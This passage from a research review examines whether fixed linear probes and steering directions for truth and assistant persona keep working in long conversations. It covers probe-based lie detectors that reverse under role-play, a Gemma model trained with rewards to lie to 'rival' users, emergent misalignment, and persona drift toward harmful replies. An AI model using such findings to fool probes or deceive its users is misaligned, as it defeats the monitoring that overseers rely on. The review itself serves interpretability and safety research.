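Lampinen and colleagues think that the model is playing a role. In their view, the conversation cues a character, such as a spiritual guide or a conscious machine, and the activations reflect what that character would consider true. This fits the argument between two copies, the weak effect of stories and the partial recovery after the self-critique. It also fits work by Joshi and colleagues, cited in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), who argue that models learn clusters of truthful and untruthful personas from their training text and infer from the context which kind is speaking.

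Alternatively, the conversation may change what the model believes. The weights stay the same, so any such belief would last only as long as the context. The scores also reverse within a turn or two when the model switches sides, and a single request for self-criticism undoes much of the change. These results count against this reading if a belief has to be stable and survive a challenge, but if a belief is only what the model currently treats as true, the two readings are hard to tell apart.

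Another possibility is that the direction always measured what the speaker sincerely believes rather than what is true. In the opposite-day prompt, the model says false things as part of a game, without playing a character who believes that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The speaker's sincere beliefs therefore match the facts in both kinds of training prompt, so the training data don't separate the two. This would explain why the direction reverses in the chakra conversation even though the training data included opposite-day prompts. It would also mean that the direction measures the same thing throughout.

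Several papers from later in 2026 bear on these readings, though they test different situations.

#### Probes that follow something other than truth

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives general support to the wrong-label reading. The researchers had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answer questions while playing 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed true and false answers after the same character's prompt, so a probe couldn't tell them apart by the prompt alone.

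They measured how well each probe ranks true answers above false ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the answers have completely changed sides. In Gemma 3 27B, four of the probes scored as follows:

| Training data for the probe | True and false answers after different prompts | Both after the character's prompt |
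|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.962 | 0.595 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.735 | 0.668 |
| The same, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.945 | 0.900 |

The best probe in the first column reversed in the second. To find out what the probes were detecting, von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which truth conflicts with something else. In one, the instructions require an answer in square brackets, and the choice is between a correct sum in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The probe trained on plain statements scored the wrong sum higher almost every time (0.035).

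Their forced-opposite questions resemble the opposite-day control. In these questions, the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, but the training labels still follow the truth. Adding them raised the score on the bracket test from 0.035 to 0.988. It also raised the score from 0.000 to 0.999 on a test whose prompt describes someone called Nora who privately believes that 7 times 6 is 13.

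Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe with a similar control on the same model that Lampinen and colleagues used, and it mostly classified the answers correctly even when the model was playing someone who denied the facts. This is some evidence against the idea that such training can't separate truth from a speaker's view. The results differ either because the chakra conversation does something that a one-line character prompt does not, or because of details of the probes. Von Klinski and colleagues read the activation at the token that ends the reply, after a full sentence, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read it at the word "Yes" or "No".

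The probe may score lower on richer roles. Its lowest score in Gemma 3 27B was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about such fully described worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one. A long conversation might build up a similarly detailed world, but they tested only single-turn prompts and leave role changes over long conversations to future work.

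#### Roles that barely change the scores

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) present the strongest challenge to the role-play reading in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then scored false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. If playing a role were enough to move claims across a truth direction, these statements should have started to score as true.

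Prompting the model to play a character, or giving it up to 32 biographical questions and answers, changed what it said but had little effect on the scores. The same was true of fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning the model on a character's replies raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the user challenged one of these false claims, the fine-tuned model defended it only 14% of the time. In a summary of the work, Sturgeon and colleagues guess that models are "very good at pretending to be wrong".

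A different kind of training had a larger effect, though still well short of a reversal. Training a model to give bad medical advice can make it harmful in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, statements denying or excusing historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time.

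This result likely differs from the chakra result because Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts mostly describe who the character is, without discussing the claims under test, whereas in the chakra conversation the model talks at length about the subject of the later questions. The position of the statements doesn't seem to be the reason. Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's message, but scoring them in the model's own reply made no significant difference. The scores did move slightly in the same direction as in the chakra conversation, with falsehoods a character would have believed scoring higher than similar falsehoods the character would have rejected.

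If this is right, neither a role nor discussion of the disputed claims is enough by itself to reverse the direction. The characters in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments gave the model a role but little discussion of the claims, and the story about the Sun gave it discussion without a role. Neither moved the scores much. The chakra conversation had both. But these experiments used different models, probes and questions, so the pattern is only a hypothesis. A direct test would give Gemma the same claims about chakras as its own statements, as a user's statements and as a character's lines in a story, in texts of equal length.

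#### Following the answer the model keeps

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to tell right from wrong answers in the first turn of a conversation, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. Lampinen and colleagues warn about this kind of frozen probe. When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, 81 wrong answers from 80 different questions stayed wrong, and the probe score rose on 79 of the questions. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and fell when the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

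The rise on unchanged errors could be the kind of uniform shift that the factuality margin cancels out, but such a shift alone can't explain the fall on right answers the model abandoned. Tran concludes that the probe tracks which answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true. But the finding generalized poorly to questions outside the probe's training data. It held for Qwen2.5-7B, had some support from Llama-3-8B, and failed for the other four models.

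The conversations also suggest that content matters more than attitude. Asking again through the fifth turn repaired only two of the 81 errors, while stating the right answer repaired 75–95%, depending on the wording. Tran also cites an experiment by Sarkar and colleagues in which two models work together in a dialogue, and one model's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a statement was true. This resembles the chakra result more than a character prompt does, because the change comes from a claim made in the conversation.

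#### Changes in angle

Context turns the difference between the activations for true and false answers away from its usual direction, and a reversal is an extreme case of this effect. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured such turns in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage before it. The truth vector v is the activation just before the true response begins minus the activation just before the false one begins. They computed the angle θ between the truth vectors with and without the passage.

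The two vectors were roughly perpendicular in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. With some of the contradicting passages, the angle between the two vectors grew again in the later layers of three of the four models.

This supports the general claim that context changes these differences, most of all when it conflicts with training. However, the angle θ can't detect whether true and false have been swapped. For each statement, the true response is either always the supporting one or always the refuting one, so swapping the labels would multiply both vectors by −1 and leave θ the same. The angle therefore measures how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, whether or not the statement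 is true.

### What remains untested

Later papers cite the reversals more often than they replicate them. *Representations in Motion*, for instance, cites them alongside the grid experiment as evidence that representations reorganize with context. The full conversation results still come mainly from one family of models and a handful of conversations. Lampinen and colleagues explain that they could try only a limited number of conversations because each one needs its own set of questions. They also studied only a few concepts.

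They also acknowledge that asking a question may itself affect the result. A sudden yes/no question about chakras might prompt the model to return to its earlier role or to drop it. The scores would then partly reflect the question's effect on the model, not only the model's state at that point in the conversation.

Researchers also do not know how the reversal comes about. One way to test whether it comes from a change of role is to use the direction that Lu and colleagues found between the helpful assistant and other characters. If the role has changed, activations should move away from the assistant end as the chakra margin falls, and pushing them back should restore the margin. Removing attention heads, as Arditi did for the grid, could show which earlier text matters. If blocking attention to the model's own replies restored the margin, but blocking attention to the user's messages did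 not, this would suggest that the role the model has been playing causes the reversal.

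## Reading a fixed concept direction in the middle of a conversation

After the chakra conversation, a developer relying on the factuality probe would have received wrong labels for claims about chakras and mostly correct labels for claims about general science. Whether such a probe can be repaired depends on how the activations have moved. Some shifts leave it working, some require only a new threshold, and others reverse its labels.

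### Four kinds of change

Suppose activations had only two entries, and researchers fitted a probe on short prompts with the direction w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0. The score is then just the first entry. In a short prompt, a true answer lies at (2, 0) and a false one at (−2, 0). A long context could change this in four ways:

| Change | True answer | False answer | Margin | Labels from the old probe |
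|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 | both right |
| Perpendicular part added | (2, 3) | (−2, 3) | 4 | both right |
| Shift | (−1, 0) | (−5, 0) | 4 | both "false" |
| Turn | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0 | no difference |
| Reversal | (−1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | −3 | both wrong |

The perpendicular part doesn't affect the score because the probe gives the second entry zero weight. The shift leaves the two answers' scores 4 apart but puts both below the threshold. A new threshold of −3 would fix this. Scoring both possible answers to a question and choosing the higher one would also work, and it needs no threshold.

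After the rotation, the old probe gives both answers a score of 0, but a refitted probe with w = (0, 1) separates them perfectly. If the difference between the answers rotates only partway, by an angle φ, and keeps its length, the gap along the old probe's direction shrinks to cos φ times its original size, so a 60-degree rotation halves it.

The reversal is the most dangerous change because scores of −1.5 and 1.5 are far from the threshold and look like confident judgments. Multiplying w by −1 would correct these two answers but mislabel those on every subject that had not reversed.

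Neither the factuality margin nor AUROC computed within one context detects the shift, although half the labels are now wrong. The average score over all answers doesn't detect the reversal, because it is 0 both before and after. A test should therefore use answers whose truth is known and report accuracy as well as the margin.

### Which changes have experiments found?

The conversations provide the best evidence that context can add to an activation without disrupting what a probe reads along a fixed direction. Context can account for most of the variance in an activation, yet the old factuality direction still ranked the answers to generic questions correctly, so much of what the context added must have had little effect along that direction. The shuffled weekdays also look like an addition, as do the grid and ring that Kowalyshyn and colleagues found in different principal components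 of the same activations, but nobody applied a previously fitted probe in those experiments.

In the consciousness conversation, Lampinen and colleagues saw all answers shift somewhat toward the non-factual side. This came with a reversal on the conversation's own topic, so it isn't a clean example of a shift. Gupta and colleagues found a cleaner one in ordinary text, where the preceding words mostly moved all seven weekdays together. Neither experiment shows a conversation that only shifts a factuality direction.

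The obvious evidence that context turns a concept direction is the angle Adarsh and colleagues measured between truth vectors with and without a relevant passage. They also compared the vectors' squared lengths. In the last layer, the ratio of the value with context to the value without it ranged from 0.85 to 1.34 across models and datasets, and was mostly above 1. Context therefore tends to keep true and false answers about as far apart as before, or slightly farther.

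However, a large angle doesn't show that an old probe would fail. The truth vector for a single statement contains features specific to that statement as well as any general direction of truth. Suppose the difference between the true and false answers is (4, 3) without context and (4, −3) with it. The vector has turned by 74 degrees and kept its length, but the gap along the probe direction w = (1, 0) is 4 in both cases. Showing that a turn harms the probe would require comparing the old probe with a refitted one on the same answers.

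Matsutani and colleagues compared an old probe with a refitted one on a language model's map of a graph, a plane in which neighboring words lie close together. When the prompt included solved demonstrations, the old probe did worse than the refitted one, which suggests that the plane had partly rotated. The comparison did not involve a direction for a concept such as truth.

The clearest reversal occurs in the conversation about chakras. Lampinen and colleagues fitted their directions only on generic questions, so we can't tell from it whether a refitted probe could still separate true claims about chakras from false ones.

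### What refitting can show

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this question in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every test trial.

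In the last layer, a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, always labeled with the true bit, had an AUROC of 1.000 on rival trials. A probe fitted on the true bit in ally trials alone had seemed to show that the truth had vanished or reversed, and its AUROC on the same activations was 0.006.

The ally trials were ambiguous. In those trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always equal, so a "truth" probe and an "answer" probe receive identical labels and come out identical. In rival trials the two labels are opposites, and the scores of this one probe must therefore satisfy

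AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

A score of 0.006 for truth is the same result as a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so it doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth. Jayabahu calls this overlap of labels perfect aliasing.

The opposite-day prompts removed this ambiguity from Lampinen and colleagues' training data, but they may not have removed the ambiguity between truth and the speaker's sincere beliefs. Researchers could check whether truth is still linearly readable in conversations like the one about chakras by fitting a probe on labeled answers from several such conversations and testing it on a new one.

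Jayabahu's result also has limits. The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the input. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. Fitting a probe on both kinds of trial requires labeled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

Refitting a probe can also create a failure that the old probe doesn't have. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals, fitted a probe on ally trials under one wording, and applied it unchanged to the other 14. The old probe's AUROC for truth on rival trials stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. When probes were refitted on the ally trials for each wording, their AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With one wording, the old probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, although both had labeled every held-out ally example correctly.

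The opposite can also happen. In a version of the game where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, directions fitted on the stated bit fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Jayabahu recommends reporting both the old and refitted probes. If only the old probe fails, the concept is still readable but the old direction no longer tracks it. The new training examples are the first thing to suspect if only the refitted probe fails.

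### From word maps to a direction such as "is a food"

In the graph experiments, Park and colleagues used PCA plots and Dirichlet energy to track the positions of words relative to one another. These experiments are often cited as evidence that concept directions change with context, but they didn't measure those directions. Two foods can end up on opposite sides of the grid and still lie on the same side of a food direction that the plot doesn't show.

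The toy model of neighbor mixing illustrates what might happen. Four words on the 4 by 4 grid are foods: apple, milk, egg and mango. Suppose that foods score 1 on a food direction and all other words score −1. None of the foods has another food as a neighbor, so one round of mixing adds −1 to each food's score and brings it to 0. The other 12 words then score between −2 and −0.67. Every food still scores higher than every other word, but the average gap has narrowed from 2 to 1.4, and all the foods now score exactly 0, which was the old threshold.

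After a second round, the lowest-scoring food is milk at −1.08 and the highest-scoring non-food word is bird at −1.11. After a third, bird scores higher than milk. A modest amount of mixing would therefore act mostly like a shift, while more would start to change the ranking. Other placements of the words would give different numbers, and a real model's MLPs might restore the original difference.

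Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a real model. One could fit the food direction on ordinary sentences, freeze it, apply it to the grid words after 200, 400 and 1,400 words of context, and compare it with a refitted probe. The test would need many random placements of the foods so that the result didn't depend on one lucky arrangement.

The meaning of a drop in the food score would depend on the context. A lower score for "strawberry" would be correct in a conversation about the product of that name. The grid context gives no reason to think that an apple has stopped being a food, so a lower score for "apple" would count against the probe.

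### Checks inside the conversation

The most direct way to check the probe is to ask questions with known answers about the conversation's topic, at the point where the developer wants to use the probe. The developer can add each question to a copy of the conversation, score both possible answers, and discard the copy. This keeps the question out of the real conversation, although it may still affect the activations in the copy.

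Generic questions can give false reassurance, because the probe would have passed them even after the chakra conversation. Adding a few topical questions doesn't solve the problem. On a test with 95 generic questions and 5 topical ones, a probe that gets every topical question wrong can still score 95%, so the two sets need separate scores. Generic questions are still useful for detecting a shift or turn that affects all subjects.

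The test should also cover neighboring topics, because the chakra conversation also lowered accuracy on questions about the model's identity. It needs enough questions to rule out a high error rate. If a probe labels 10 out of 10 correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 out of 30, the limit is about 10%.

Testing at the same number of turns may not be enough. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues used the content of each user message to predict where the model's next reply would fall along their direction between the helpful assistant and other characters. The message explained 53–77% of the variance in that position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Because the latest message strongly predicts the position, a check made after a coding question may not hold after a plea for emotional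 support. Hosseini and colleagues also found that how context changes the geometry depends on the kind of task.

A direction that reads a concept well can be a poor way to change behavior, so steering has to be tested separately. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, Jayabahu pushed activations along two directions at layer 32 and measured how often the model told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. Pushing along the better truth probe kept this rate between 37% and 52%. Pushing along the direction fitted on ally trials, which was a worse truth probe in rival trials, changed the rate much more, from 16% to 93%. This second direction may simply have pushed the model toward answering "1", since the push was the same in every trial.

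Testing steering in short prompts is not enough either, because the chakra conversation reversed the effect of steering and the consciousness conversation did not. The developer has to test steering in the kind of conversation where it will be used, and measure the model's answers as well as the probe's scores. If a representation is inert in that conversation, as Lepori and colleagues suspect of the word map, changing it may have no effect.

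### Sparse autoencoders and temporal feature analysis

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) express an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. Researchers also usually interpret these vectors without regard to context. They label a vector after looking at texts where it is active, and then assume the label holds throughout a text. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this assumption may be wrong in a long conversation.

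In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues identify a related assumption. The training objective of an SAE adds up a separate penalty for each token, which amounts to assuming that the sets of active vectors at different positions are independent and drawn from the same distribution. An SAE should then need about as many vectors late in a text as early on, but they found that the number of dimensions in real activations grows as the text goes on.

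Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, divides the activation x at position t into two parts:

x(t) = D z_p(t) + D z_n(t)

D is the dictionary, and z_p and z_n are the weights on its vectors. An attention layer computes the predictable part, z_p, from the preceding activations. The novel part, z_n, is a sparse code for whatever remains. Only the novel part has to be independent from one token to the next.

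Lubana and colleagues trained this method and several SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. On web text, the method and the best SAE each explained 79% of the variance. In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events. In chats, it separated the user's tokens from the model's.

The researchers also gave the model a 500-word walk on a graph of nine words. A PCA plot of the predictable part showed the graph clearly, while plots of the novel part and the SAE codes showed it only partially. When the researchers replaced the predictable part at the last word with the one for another node, the model's predictions changed as the graph would suggest for only four of the nine nodes. Edits to the novel part and the SAE codes didn't work for any node. Replacing the predictable part, like other edits of this kind, may have changed which word the activation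 resembled.

In principle, the method could help with a shift. In the two-dimensional example, the context moves both answers by (−3, 0). If the predictable part captured this movement, subtracting it would return the answers to (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The method would help less with a reversal, where the two answers swap sides and there is no common movement to subtract. It also uses the same dictionary D at every position, so it changes how the amount of each vector is estimated but still assumes that the vector's direction and meaning are fixed. Lubana and colleagues did not test it on reversed factuality.

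The method also works best in the middle layers. At layer 26 of a Llama model, about four fifths of the way through, the novel part tended to dominate during training.

### How context and steering add up

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats context and steering as two ways to change how strongly a model favors a concept. In the main experiments, the concept is a persona, such as a narcissist. The prompt contains up to 128 questions about whether the model would say a given statement, each answered as the persona would. The researchers then ask a new question, with or without steering, and measure the probability of the persona's answer.

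They describe the result with a single formula:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The odds are the probability of the persona's answer divided by the probability of the other answer, so log odds of 0 mean the persona's answer has a 50% probability. N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the model's initial leaning, usually negative for these personas. The constant a sets how much steering counts, γ sets how much examples count, and α makes each further example count for less.

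Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than the alternative:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, let a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, N* = 4² = 16. Steering toward the persona with m = 1 lowers N* to 3² = 9, and steering away with m = −1 raises it to 5² = 25.

The formula fits well within the range of steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues modeled. In Llama-3.1-8B, its predictions for strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini.

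If the formula holds, a fixed amount of steering against a persona can only delay it, because the term for the examples keeps growing. The formula also treats *a* as a constant, so the same amount of steering must have the same effect on the log odds in every context. Bigelow and colleagues derive this from the linear representation hypothesis, but in the chakra conversation *a* would have had to change sign. Their test was unlikely to reveal such a change, because every prompt was a list of similar questions with consistent answers. The formula therefore describes that kind of context well and is a useful baseline for others. A developer could fit *a* on short prompts and measure it again in long conversations. A clear difference would show that the effect of steering had changed.

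Bigelow and colleagues also computed their steering vectors from prompts with several examples instead of one question. At equal length, these vectors had a weaker effect, which they hadn't expected. Extracting a direction in a longer context therefore does not always improve it.

### Persona drift along the assistant axis

Lu and colleagues give the most developed example of reading a fixed direction throughout a conversation. They had three models, including Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, talk to simulated users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed in the assistant's range when they helped with code or writing, but drifted toward other characters in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

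A lower score could mean that the model is behaving less like the assistant, or that the context has shifted the scores for some other reason. To test whether the score predicts behavior, the researchers asked a model to play a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. Lower scores in the first turn correlated with more harmful replies in the second (magnitudes of 0.39–0.52). This is evidence that the direction tracks something relevant, but it comes from two-turn conversations. The score also doesn't identify the character. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful replies.

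Activation capping sets a minimum for the score. If v is the direction, scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum, each activation h becomes

h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0)

With v = (1, 0) and τ = 1, an activation at (−1, 3) moves to (1, 3), while one at (2, 3) doesn't change. Unlike in ordinary steering, the size of the push depends on how far the score has fallen below τ, so it can increase as the model drifts.

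The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of scores from their role-playing data and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. In a few case studies of longer conversations, the cap also prevented harmful replies, including one that encouraged suicidal thoughts.

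Capping would push a model the wrong way if the direction reversed, as the factuality direction did when the topic was chakras. Capping reduced harm, which is evidence that the direction didn't reverse in the cases tested. Testing more long conversations would show how far this result extends.

### The case for fixed directions

Fixed directions take little compute to use, and there is good evidence that they often still work when the context changes. For example, they worked on the generic questions in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain factual statements and applied them to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Adarsh and colleagues report that probes of this kind also worked on questions about a supplied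 passage and on summaries.

*Legible Failures* (2026) tests a probe for binding errors, in which a model matches the wrong items in its prompt. The probe, fitted once and then frozen, detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested. This held with new vocabulary, new filler text and a new amount of interfering material, with an average advantage of 0.100. When two of these changes occurred together, the probe kept its advantage in five of the six models.

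Directions in early layers may be especially stable. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) fitted a direction that predicts whether a model will successfully assemble a word from its pieces. The direction reached an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 in natural text. This property is much simpler than factuality, and the model computes it before later layers add most of the wider context.

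These successes cover changes in wording, task and surrounding text, but not conversations in which the model has repeatedly asserted the opposite of what the probe should detect. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes struggle with long and multi-turn inputs, which production systems face. A fixed direction seems a reasonable default for subjects that the conversation doesn't dispute, if the developer checks its threshold on inputs of realistic length. For claims that the model has already defended in the conversation, the probe's score should carry little weight unless the probe still correctly classifies known answers on the same topic.
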